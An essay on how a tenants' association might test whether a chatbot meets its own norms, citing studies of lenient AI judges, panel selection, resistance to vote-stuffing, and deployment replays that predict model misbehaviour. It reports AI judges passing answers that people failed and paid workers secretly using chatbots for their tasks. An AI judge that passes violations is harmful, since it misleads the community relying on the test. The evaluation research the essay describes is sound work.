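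These are good results for a small study, but the public never judged any outputs. People saw some examples of chatbot behaviour when the researchers introduced the topic, and then voted only on objectives. The 0.841 measures how well GPT-4o, using rules that mental health experts had helped write, reproduced the ratings of mental health experts. It does not show whether the people who voted on the objectives would have recognised the high-scoring responses as what they had asked for.

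The near-unanimous support is also less impressive because it is hard to vote against an outcome such as "The user avoids impulsive actions", just as CIP's communities found it easy to agree on "be respectful". Disagreement may return when somebody has to decide what a compassionate reply sounds like. An earlier process that asked the public about a policy for chatbot behaviour on mental health reached only 76 per cent support. Konya and colleagues suspect they did better because they separated values from predictions, and that may be part of the reason.

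### Which norms the argument covers

The argument for leaving judgment to experts works well when a norm aims at an effect that readers can't see in the answer, such as medical safety. A layperson can't tell by reading which of two kind-sounding responses is safer for someone at risk of suicide. Clinicians can do better, and an AI model can sometimes apply their standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), GPT-4o applied a clinical rubric to chatbot conversations, and its reliability against the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

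The argument is much weaker for norms about tone, respect and custom. Suppose the tenants have a norm against talking down to people. If a tenant feels patronised by an answer, her reaction is what the norm is about, not a forecast that a professional could improve on. She might be unusual, but the way to find out is to ask more tenants.

Expertise also can't settle some choices about a community's customs. Braille notetakers, electronic devices for reading and writing braille, come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, so an expert would accept pictures of either. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), blind and low-vision participants consistently preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it emphasized tactile culture more and suited their campaign for public investment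 in accessible technology.

Compassion, which is on Konya and colleagues' list, seems to belong with these norms. Their experts' rule for it was that the chatbot should always acknowledge the user's distress immediately, for example by saying it was really sorry to hear about it. Some communities would find that comforting, while others would find it hollow coming from a machine, and experts can't tell from their clinical training which reaction a community would have.

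Many norms mix the two kinds of question. With norm 7, a lawyer should say what rights the tenant gives up by signing and whether refusing tonight really forfeits the money. Members should decide whether the answer would push a frightened tenant with cash on the table towards signing. The association could give the panel a short factual note from a lawyer with each answer, so that members have much less to guess but still reach the verdict themselves.

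Experts don't always provide a fixed standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health after receiving the same instructions. Their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. Interviews showed that each applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy. When experts disagree this way, choosing which one to follow is partly a choice of values, and the community has as much right to make that choice as the developer.

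### Community members and AI judges on the same answers

In an Indian project called Samiksha, community members and AI judges rated the same answers. Microsoft Research India, CIP and Karya, an organisation that offers paid data work, ran the project in the summer of 2025 (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*). Five civil-society organisations in healthcare advised on what people ask and what makes an answer good. Fifteen data workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 health questions from their own experience, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue.

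Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 answered the questions. Twenty-three native speakers, twelve of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and explained each choice in a voice note. They also compared answers in pairs. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M served as AI judges and did the same rating and comparison.

The AI judges gave nearly everything high marks. Their scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.07, against 0.27 for the human raters. The two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human raters' scores. Sarvam-M's helpfulness scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. People marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weaknesses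 in the language that the AI judges tended to overlook.

The AI judges did better at choosing between models. All of them ranked Llama last. But in the paired comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. A community that relied on GPT-4o would have avoided the worst model but picked the one people liked less of the other two.

The low correlations partly reflect the AI judges' high marks for almost everything, since scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. Some of the variation in people's scores may also be noise. The human raters said they found accuracy hard to assess, as Konya and colleagues would predict, and Hamna and colleagues now want experts to judge accuracy and safety on a separate rubric. Still, the AI judges' consistency is not a good reason to prefer them, because a judge that passes every answer is perfectly consistent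 but never finds a violation.

Other researchers have found similar leniency in medicine. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges assessed 50 answers to questions that left out information a doctor would need. They rated the answers as appropriate 14 to 32 percentage points more often than the stricter of two independent clinicians did, though the gap was less clear against the more lenient one. Such leniency can change the result of an acceptance test. If the tenants allow violations in 5 per cent of answers and the AI judge misses half of all violations, a chatbot that breaks the norms in almost 10 per cent of its answers will pass.

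### When an AI judge can beat a handful of people

The best case for AI judges comes from a different task, predicting what a group thinks on average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a few members' opinions are a poor estimate of the whole group's.

An example shows why. Suppose 60 per cent of the 300 tenants would find a certain answer disrespectful. If the association asks one randomly chosen member, the reply counts as 1 for disrespectful or 0 for not. As an estimate of 0.6, it has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the replies of several members divides this error by the number asked, which gives 0.048 for five members and 0.012 for twenty. An AI judge that predicts 80 per cent is off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04. On average, that is more accurate than asking five members but less accurate than asking seven.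 Asking the AI judge again doesn't help, because it will make much the same mistake.

Amin and colleagues asked language models to predict what percentage of the targeted gender group would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 people from that group had rated each comment's toxicity. For women's ratings, one model prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. Models that reasoned before answering often did worse, apparently because they started applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions.

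For the tenants, this means that a panel of three is too small to speak for 300, and that an AI judge might do as well as the panel. But the predictions got worse as groups became smaller or more specific, and an association with its own twelve norms is a very specific group. Telling the AI judge to answer as a tenant may not help. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that giving AI judges a demographic profile moved their judgments closer to those of some groups but further from those of others, especially minorities.

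Even an accurate prediction that members would accept the chatbot is not the same as their accepting it, just as an accurate opinion poll is not an election. Amin and colleagues themselves say that in high-stakes settings people's own decision may matter more than statistical accuracy.

### Letting members write the rubric

Members could also write down what they look for and let someone else check for it. Johnson and colleagues tried this with 27 people: 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each group dealt with two objects from its own culture, such as the white guide cane or the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border.

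In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at generated images and real photographs of each object, or heard descriptions of them. They said whether each image was fit to represent the object in public and why, then listed the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these reasons into five to ten yes-or-no criteria per object, and an image had to meet all of them to pass. For the guide cane, these included a straight handle, a tip at the bottom, some white on the body and no candy-cane stripes. The participants responded to actual outputs, unlike the people who wrote norms in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

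The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write rubrics without help from the communities. Its rubric for the saree was quite close to the community's. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which would be useless to a blind person.

When a researcher applied the community rubrics by hand, the result matched the participants' majority verdict for over 80 per cent of the workshop images. That figure probably overstates how well the rubrics work, because the researchers had written the criteria from discussions of those same images. They also left out any criterion that participants disagreed about, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. This makes a rubric easier to apply, but Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it can also favour the dominant view.

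For norm 7, the tenants' rubric might cover whether the answer tells the tenant to wait for advice before signing, whether the tenant can get that advice before the deadline, and whether anything in the answer encourages signing first. An answer that gives the clinic's address and then advises signing tonight would fail. A rubric like this restores the doorstep situation to the norm without adding 300 lines of definitions. But it can only catch failures that members have thought of, so the panel should also judge some answers without it and add any new complaints to it.

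### How to check an AI judge against the panel

If the tenants want an AI judge to apply their rubric to more answers than they can read, they should first test it on a set of answers that several members have judged separately. They must keep this set from whoever writes the judge's instructions. Otherwise that person can adjust the instructions until the judge agrees with the members on these particular answers.

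The next step is to find out how often members agree with one another, because the AI judge has to meet that standard. In *Reflect*, people and the AI judge agreed on whether a response broke a principle 89 per cent of the time for one set of principles and 81 per cent for another. Bell and colleagues could call this reasonable because people agreed with each other only 85 and 80 per cent of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, reports 86.7 per cent agreement between its AI judge and human annotators, compared with 88.9 per cent among the annotators.

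*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer way to compare an AI judge with human raters. Researchers often compare the AI judge with the panel's median score but compare people only with other individuals, whose scores are noisier, and this makes the AI judge look better than it is. He, Shan and colleagues instead compare each person's scores with the median of the others' scores, and use the result as the standard the AI judge has to match. The method needs at least four people to rate each item, because with three, each person is compared with the median of only two scores, which is still noisy.

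They applied the method to three collections of ratings from software engineering. The best AI judges from the original studies fell below the human standard overall, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. Some AI judges had seemed to outperform people on items that people disagreed about, but selecting items because certain people disagreed on them makes those people look unreliable. When the researchers put a person in the AI judge's place for code summaries, that person gained the same apparent advantage. The tenants should report results separately for answers that split the panel, and be sceptical of a vendor's claim that its AI judge handles those answers better than members do.

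A single agreement figure can also hide most of what the tenants need to know. Suppose members find violations in 10 of 100 answers. The AI judge catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 2 of the other 90 answers. It agrees with the members on 92 per cent of the answers but misses 6 of the 10 violations. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) therefore recommends reporting misses and false alarms separately for every language and dialect, alongside the accuracy of native speakers on the same cases. The tenants could do the same for each language their members speak, and for groups such as older tenants, who may read the chatbot's tone differently.

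The figures should also be separate for each norm. When Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o apply their rubrics to 300 new images, its verdicts matched a researcher's 78 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the object. On individual criteria, agreement ranged from 98 per cent on whether a cane was white to 39 per cent on whether the braille cells were valid. Agreement was below 50 per cent for a tenth of the criteria, and many of the criteria GPT-4o judged badly mattered a great deal to participants. It accepted 17 per cent of the images of the Chundan Vallam, a Keralan racing boat, although the researcher had found none of them acceptable.

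*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found the same unevenness with five AI judges. Their agreement with people was 88 per cent as high as people's agreement with one another on the quality of answers about culture, but only 58 and 66 per cent as high on two more subjective rubrics. Passing the test for "gives the clinic's address" therefore doesn't show that an AI judge can assess "doesn't talk down to tenants". Agreement from a second AI judge adds little reassurance, since the two judges in Samiksha agreed with each other far more than with people.

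Hamna and colleagues propose that AI judges do most of the sorting and people check the most important or risky decisions. For the tenants, this would mean sending an answer back to members when the AI judge changes its verdict on a second run, when two AI judges disagree, or when the answer involves a norm on which the AI judge did poorly in testing. These checks won't catch an AI judge that is consistently and confidently wrong, as the lenient ones in Samiksha often were. So members should also read a random sample of the answers it has passed, and if they keep finding violations of a norm, they should judge that norm themselves.

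## Who should sit on the panel?

If members do most of the judging, the association has to decide which members. The tenants who pushed for norm 7 know what it was for, but they may want the chatbot to pass, or may read their own intention into a vague answer. Members who didn't help write the norms lack that knowledge and have no attachment to the norms. Their judgments can show whether the norms reflect the views of the whole association or only those of the members who wrote them.

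For the panel, a norm author is someone who proposed the norms and argued over them. A tenant who only voted on them can count as a fresh member. If voting counted as authorship, a vote open to all 300 tenants would make nearly everyone a norm author.

### Should authors judge their own norms?

Bouricius (2013) argues in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* that the people who draft a law should not cast the final vote on it. The model is ancient Athens, where a Council of 500 chosen by lot prepared proposals and separate panels of 1,001, also chosen by lot, had to approve new laws. In the modern version, small groups of volunteers would write proposals, a larger body would revise them, and a new jury would hear arguments for and against each one and vote by secret ballot. Bouricius worries that people who deliberate together fall into groupthink or polarise. Drafters also have a reason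 to moderate their proposals if they know that strangers will make the final decision.

This applies only partly to the tenants. A jury can read a bill for itself, but someone judging an answer against norm 7 needs to know why the norm was written. Authors also don't always judge the results of their work leniently.

In 2021 a French citizens' convention on climate, which began with 150 people chosen at random, met for the last time to grade the government's response to its proposals. Members gave the response 3.7 out of 10 overall, and 2.5 on whether the measures would meet the target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent before 2030, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. The government said it had implemented 75 of the proposals and was working on another 71. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention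 for the Climate* that 20 per cent of the recommendations had been adopted, and another 51 per cent had been adopted in modified form.

The authors' marks measured something different from that count, though they look severe beside it. A proposal can become law in a weakened form that misses its purpose, and the people who wrote it are well placed to notice. The High Council on Climate, a separate review body, had also called the government's bill weak. The marks therefore show that authors can judge harshly when someone else implements their proposals, not that they judge badly. The tenants would be in that position if an outside developer tuned their chatbot. In Montréal, some of the judges may have supplied the training comparisons, which gives more reason to suspect leniency.

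### Measuring the difference with a split panel

The tenants could seat, say, 12 members who helped write the norms and 12 who didn't, to find out how much having written them affects a panelist's judgments. All panelists judge the same answers alone, before any discussion, without knowing whether each came from the norm-tuned model or the baseline. For each answer, they say whether it breaks a norm and, separately, whether they would want the association to send it to a tenant.

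If the two groups find the same violations, but fresh members would refuse to send many answers that authors would send, the fresh members understand the norms but want something different. The community should then review the norms.

If the authors and the fresh members disagree about the violations themselves, the authors may know something the others don't, or they may be loyal to their own project. To test for knowledge, the organisers can give a random half of the fresh members a short note from the authors on what each norm was for. If the members with the note judge much as the authors do, the wording of the norms left something out. To test for loyalty, the organisers can add a last batch of answers and reveal the source of a random half. If the authors pass the tuned model's answers more often when they know the source, they are favouring their own project.

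A panel of this size can detect only fairly large differences. Suppose that, within each group, the share of answers a member fails varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the groups is then

10 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 4.1 points

so the gap has to exceed 8 or 9 points before chance becomes a poor explanation. The comparison of fresh members with and without the note has only six people on each side and needs a gap of about 13 points. Showing everyone more answers helps only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from which people happened to sit on the panel.

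None of the trials so far ran such a comparison, though the two latecomers in Montréal come closest. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) offers a precedent for the fresh half. It produced five statements on abortion, each meant to represent a fifth of the US population, and asked a fresh sample of 100 US residents to rate them. To see how well the statements represented the sample, it then matched 20 people to each one so that the average rating was as high as possible. The tenants could likewise ask fresh members to rate the twelve norms before anyone sees an output. Otherwise, a member who already dislikes norm 7 may fail the chatbot for following it.

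If the association has room for only one kind of member, it should choose fresh members and give each of them the authors' note. They can then draw on what the authors know while keeping a detachment that the authors lack. If the panel includes both kinds, the association should decide beforehand whose judgments count towards the pass rule and report the two groups' results separately.

### Where to find the members

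It isn't obvious who belongs to "the community." *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes the same dispute over "the public" at a workshop on public feedback for AI, held at UC Berkeley in August 2026. The public could mean a product's users, the people who answer polls and join paid studies, or anyone who wants to report a problem. Records of real conversations show how users behave in their own setting, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask about both in a study, but that takes people out of their own setting.

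Users also tend to like AI more than other people do. Dai recalls poll results in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A panel of likely users would leave out the older tenant who has always rung the advice line and will lose it if the chatbot replaces it. She should have a chance of a seat because the decision affects her too.

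A panel can be chosen by lot, a method called sortition, usually with quotas that fix how many seats each group gets. Quotas matter in small panels. If 30 of 300 tenants speak mainly Spanish, a plain draw of 20 members would include none of them about 11 per cent of the time, while a proportional quota would guarantee them two seats. Organisers often invite people at random and then draw the panel from those who say yes, as British Columbia did for its Citizens' Assembly. Bouricius calls this a lottery of the willing and accepts that it gives up some representativeness in exchange for commitment.

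Even a fair lottery can select only people on the list it draws from. The people who know most about norm 7 are those who signed on the doorstep and moved out, and they have probably dropped off the association's membership roll. The free legal clinic may still have their phone numbers. Partner organisations can reach people who would ignore a letter from strangers, and Montréal's researchers relied on 30 such organisations. But these organisations miss anyone who has no dealings with them, and their staff may suggest the articulate clients they like without meaning to bias the panel.

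An open call costs almost nothing and brings in people with something to say. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose building evaluation on reports from individuals once a system is in use. Relying on volunteers suits an audit better than an acceptance test, because people with a grievance or an interest come forward first, and their reports can't show how common a problem is. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on events where members of the public try to make AI systems misbehave, makes a related distinction between instrumental and deliberative feedback.

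Paid online platforms can supply hundreds of judges within days, which helps if the community is a whole country. They won't have 20 members of one tenants' association. They also miss people who don't do paid tasks online, and some of their workers let a chatbot do the task. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared workers' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on one platform. About 1 per cent of 712,930 submissions showed AI help, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of those. The true rate could be higher, because workers who donate their chat histories may have less to hide, or lower, because everyone in this sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

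At 1 per cent, AI help would rarely change a large panel's verdict, but on a small panel a single habitual user could turn one seat into an undisclosed AI judge. Researchers almost always paid for AI-assisted work, even when their instructions had forbidden AI. Half of that work involved choosing from a limited set of options, as a panelist does when answering "violation or no violation", and the platform's detector for AI-written text does not cover such answers. In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the recruitment company Prolific promises researchers credit worth double the cost of any submission that its checks flag as an AI agent's. It also checks participants' identities. These measures help to show that a participant is a real person, but they can't show that she belongs to the community.

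For the tenants, a lottery with quotas is probably best, with a few seats reserved for the legal clinic to fill with people who have left.

### A lottery applied to training data

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether sortition makes a model follow a public's norms more closely. They started with 1,394 people who had rated chatbot responses for PRISM, a public dataset that includes details about its raters. From this group they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Their lottery, LEXIMIN, chooses among panels that meet the quotas for these characteristics. It sets the odds to give the person least likely to be chosen the best possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. People who match on all seven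 characteristics get equal chances.

They used the ratings to train several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The "Hard Panel" version used only the ratings from the 145 raters. The "Soft Panel" version used everyone's ratings, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection. They compared these with a version trained on the whole pool without weights, a version trained on 230 raters whom PRISM marks as a representative US group, and the unmodified base model.

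Sana and colleagues judged the five models against the public constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI*, which they count as 75 clauses. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all, and ranked the models' answers. It ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers presented in a new order each time. The Hard Panel model came first, followed by the US group, the Soft Panel, the full pool and the base model. The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models.

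Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values. Their own mathematics gives a reason for caution. Averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, Hard Panel training aims to minimise

(1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

where k is the panel size, πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ measures how badly the model fits that rater's choices. Soft Panel training minimises exactly the same quantity. If a representative mix of people were all that mattered, the two should have done about equally well. In fact the Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model in 61.8 per cent of comparisons and the Soft Panel model did so in only 52.0 per cent.

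Much of the Hard Panel's lead therefore probably comes from something else. The researchers drew only one panel, and it may have done well by chance. Both models trained on small groups of raters also beat both models trained on the whole pool, so repeating a small dataset many times may have helped. When the researchers trained the small-group models for fewer steps, the order stayed the same but the gaps narrowed. The quotas were meant to match the US, but only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US.

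The study offers even less guidance on who should judge a finished model. A lottery selected the people whose preferences went into the training, and an AI judge did all the ranking. Neither the panel members nor the people who wrote the constitution saw any answers. The tenants can also use a lottery, but they still have no evidence that a panel chosen this way reaches better verdicts.

### Is it enough to belong?

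All these routes assume that a member of the community can recognise a bad answer. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, found that members can't always do so. They studied how language models describe nine communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border. One model answered yes when asked directly whether the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share the same culture, but when asked to write about that culture, it generated text denying any connection across the border.

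An annotator can catch this, or a less obvious omission, only if they know what the text should have included. The researchers first accepted anyone who either belonged to the community or had training in ethnology, the study of peoples and their cultures. But they found that membership alone didn't reliably predict familiarity with the facts in their questions. A member may know her own village's customs well but not the community's historical or linguistic ties in the next country. For the final round, they required both membership and training.

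Sun and colleagues give no figures for how members without training performed. They also used one annotator per community, so we can't tell from their data whether another member would have disagreed. Even the trained annotators worked from reference cards that the lead author had compiled on each community from scholarly sources.

Their requirement makes sense for a test of historical facts, but the tenants shouldn't copy it for most of their norms. Formal study doesn't make someone a better judge of whether an answer talks down to her. Where norm 7 depends on law, a lawyer's note can supply the facts. Requiring credentials would shrink an already small pool and favour the better educated, who may have picked up their teachers' outlook. Bouricius would screen members of the revising body for little more than the ability to read and understand background material. The association could brief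 every panel member and ask a few factual questions afterwards. If many members get the same question wrong, the fault is probably in the briefing.

### Pay, consent and dropout

Dai notes that a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. The workshop's participants were unsure how such low pay affects who takes part. Pay presumably matters more to a tenant who would have to give up a shift than to one with free evenings. Paying 20 members $20 an hour for five hours would cost the association $2,000. Providing childcare would probably help as much as the pay to bring in single parents.

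Unpaid evaluation burdens small communities most. Sun and colleagues recruited nine annotators through social media, and each scored 16 responses without pay. That is a modest favour to ask once, but few members of a small community will have the right training, so the next research team will ask the same people.

Quotas can have the same effect. Suppose 40 tenants volunteer, three of them Tamil speakers, and the association reserves two of the 20 seats for Tamil speakers. Each Tamil speaker has a 67 per cent chance of selection, compared with 49 per cent for everyone else. If the association tests the chatbot four times a year, each Tamil speaker will serve nearly three times on average and the others about twice. Paying people for every session and letting them skip some would help, even if a seat sometimes stays empty.

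Consent to write norms doesn't cover judging outputs. Sun and colleagues gave their annotators a bilingual information sheet, warned them that the subject could be politically sensitive, and replaced their names with pseudonyms. The tenants have a more immediate worry, which is that a landlord might learn who gave a failing mark to an answer that favoured landlords. The association should tell members who will see their judgments and whether the developer may train on those judgments. It should also tell them that they can stop at any point and still be paid for the work they have done.

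Some panel members will drop out between the writing and the judging. Of the 150 French citizens, 119 registered for the final vote, a loss of about a fifth. The absentees might have thought better of the government, or they might have stayed away because they were disgusted with it. But their absence can't have changed the broad result. If everyone who registered voted, scores of 10 out of 10 from all 31 absentees would have raised the overall mark only from 3.7 to 5.0.

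The tenants can run the same check by counting every missing member first as a pass and then as a fail. If the verdict changes, too many people have left for it to be reliable. To end up with 12 authors after a similar loss, they would need to invite about 15. Fresh members are easier to replace, provided the organisers draw reserves in the same lottery instead of recruiting friends at the last minute.

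### What if an organised group gets in?

Some people will want a particular verdict regardless of the model's answers. A landlord might encourage friendly tenants to volunteer, and so might the company selling the chatbot. If 30 of the 300 members act as a bloc, they could take all 20 seats through an open call. In a random draw from the whole membership, they would get two seats on average, with a less than 1 per cent chance of getting six or more. But if only 60 members agree to serve and the whole bloc is among them, it will get ten seats on average. A lottery protects the panel less when fewer ordinary members agree to serve, which is another reason to pay them.

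In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft and colleagues simulate an attack of this kind on a committee that decides which provisions enter an AI constitution. They report that the process stays stable when half of the citizens are bad actors, provided that 75 per cent of the committee acts in good faith. In their model, 1,000 citizens propose provisions and the committee has 50 seats. Developers hold 25 of the seats, and the simulation assumes they are all honest. Citizens chosen by lottery hold the other 25. If half the citizens are bad actors, about half of those 25 will be too, so the 75 per cent follows from the way the seats are divided.

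Honest members recognise a harmful provision 85 per cent of the time, and bad actors vote for it 95 per cent of the time. A run succeeds if at least 90 per cent of the provisions in the final document are harmless. When bad actors tried to push harmful provisions through, at least 95 per cent of runs succeeded as long as bad actors made up no more than 55 per cent of citizens. When they only flooded the committee with false claims that a provision was contested, the limit was 80 per cent.

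The voting rule explains most of this. A harmful provision needs 25 votes. If x of the 50 members are bad actors, it can expect

0.95x + 0.15(50 − x)

votes, which reaches 25 when x is about 22. With half of the seats in safe hands, bad actors need 22 of the remaining 25. Without reserved seats they need 22 of 50, or 44 per cent. Beltoft and colleagues also varied the developers' share of seats, in runs where at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors using a mixture of the two attacks. The median share of harmless provisions was 100 per cent when developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58 per cent when they held half, and zero when they held a quarter or none.

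An acceptance panel can't use this protection because it is judging the developer's work, and giving a chatbot vendor half the votes would do little to reassure the tenants.

The simulation isn't evidence about real panels, because no people took part and the researchers chose every probability, including how often honest people are right. Its bad actors never coordinate, whereas a landlord's friends would agree on their votes in advance and try to win over the other panelists. Each simulated provision is also objectively harmful or harmless, but a real panel can't look up whether an answer pushes a frightened tenant towards signing.

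The tenants can still restrict the draw to people who joined before the association announced the test, so that nobody joins just to vote. Panel members can declare any ties to landlords or the vendor, and they can judge in secret, which makes it harder for anyone buying votes to check how a member voted. But the association shouldn't exclude people who opposed norm 7, because without them the panel couldn't show whether the norms represent anyone besides the people who wrote them.

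## Which outputs should the panel see, and how many?

Once the tenants' association has its 24 panel members, it needs chatbot answers for them to judge. Those answers depend on the questions asked, which can come from members, from real use, or from people trying to make the chatbot fail. The collection of questions a test draws on is its sampling frame. The same chatbot might break the norms in 1 per cent of its answers with one frame and 30 per cent with another, and both figures would be correct.

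### Three sources of questions

Members can write questions quickly, and they know which situations matter. Mushkani reports that 24 participants in Montréal wrote 440 prompts for the image model in a single workshop. The tenants could do the same and make sure their questions include the doorstep, the cash and the deadline. But the violation rate on these questions doesn't predict the rate in actual use, because members write about what they remember. People who have seen evictions will ask about evictions, while most tenants may want to know who pays for the boiler. Members who wrote the norms may also give the answer away by accident, for instance by asking "Should I see a lawyer before I sign this?"

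To estimate how often the chatbot will break a norm, the association needs a random sample of tenants' real questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled recent ChatGPT conversations at random, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers compared the counts with what happened after release.

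They also compared this method with a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

The replays were less reliable about the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no evidence that the replays were more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The replays predicted that the model would run pointless web searches, using the search tool as a calculator, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest prediction errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product.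 The tenants should therefore test the complete chatbot, including any search tool or clinic directory it will use.

Questions meant to provoke failure are useful for finding faults but not for measuring how common they are. OpenAI built one set of tests around cases its existing models had handled badly, and warns in its safety report that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Suppose the chatbot fails 12 of 40 questions that tenants wrote to trip it up, or 30 per cent. If one in 200 real questions is like these, such questions will produce violations in only about 0.15 per cent of real answers. The 30 per cent also depends on who wrote the questions, since a more determined or inventive group would get a higher figure from the same chatbot.

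Failing to provoke a fault can still be strong evidence that the model doesn't have it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines an attack that succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time in ten against a safe one. One failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer, when those prompts are used to judge whether harm occurs once in 1,000 answers or once in 2,000. But the tenants won't know these success rates for their own attacks, and if an attack works equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure isn't evidence of safety.

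| Source of questions | What the panel can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own questions | How the chatbot handles situations members care about | How often it will break a norm in use |
| A random sample of real questions | Roughly how often it will break a norm, if use stays similar | Whether it copes with situations too rare to appear in the sample |
| Questions meant to provoke failure | Whether a particular failure can happen | How common that failure is |

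The association should use all three and report them separately, but base its limit on violations on the random sample.

Before launch there are no chatbot conversations to sample. Volunteers on the telephone advice line could note callers' questions for a month, with permission, although people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a neighbour. Public chat data is another possible source. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and predicted OpenAI's real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. That is impressive for old data but too imprecise for an acceptance test, because a predicted violation rate of 2 per cent could mean a real rate anywhere from 0.7 to 6 per cent. Few WildChat users had urgent problems with a landlord, either. A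 small trial with volunteers would give the tenants better questions.

### What people wanted and whether they got it

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that records why people asked and whether the answer worked, both of which are missing from conversation logs. Users share a conversation, describe it, state its purpose, say how it went, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

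In a two-week pilot, 26 US college students used ChatGPT as they normally would and submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5. Yet in 45 conversations, about 23 per cent, the student's comments or rating showed that they hadn't achieved their goal, most often because ChatGPT misunderstood the request (15 conversations). One student gave a 4 to a conversation with 16 follow-up exchanges, although they noted that about a tenth of what ChatGPT had written was inaccurate. An acceptance test based on satisfaction ratings would have passed many of the 45.

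Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for single exchanges. The follow-ups probably didn't cause the failures, since people tend to write again when the first answer is no good. But a panel that saw only answers to opening questions would miss the conversations most likely to go wrong. The tenants should include answers from later in a conversation, as Williams and colleagues did, and show the panel all the messages that came before each one.

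Ojewale and colleagues asked for conversations worth reflecting on, so the 23 per cent, like figures from other volunteered reports, is not a failure rate in use. They suggest adding an option that collects a random share of conversations automatically. They want communities to define success in their own terms, but they wrote the form and the failure categories themselves, and they recommend that future communities help design both.

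The pilot's researchers also told students not to submit sensitive conversations. For tenants, the same rule could exclude the cash offers and eviction threats the norms were written for. Users can also report only the failures they notice. The students' reports revealed factual errors in seven conversations, and the researchers treat that number as a minimum. A tenant who signed away her home on the chatbot's bad advice might well report that it was very helpful because she didn't know the advice was bad. Tenants' reports are a good guide to which situations to test, but the panel should still decide what counts as a violation.

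### Covering the norms

A random sample can miss the situations that matter most. If one question in 60 involves signing something, a sample of 181 will contain about three. The usual remedy is to stratify, or divide the questions into groups and draw a set number from each. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) drew five prompts from each risk category, about 225 in all. The tenants could list the situations in which each of their 12 norms applies, such as a repair, a rent rise or a cash offer to leave, and draw five questions for each.

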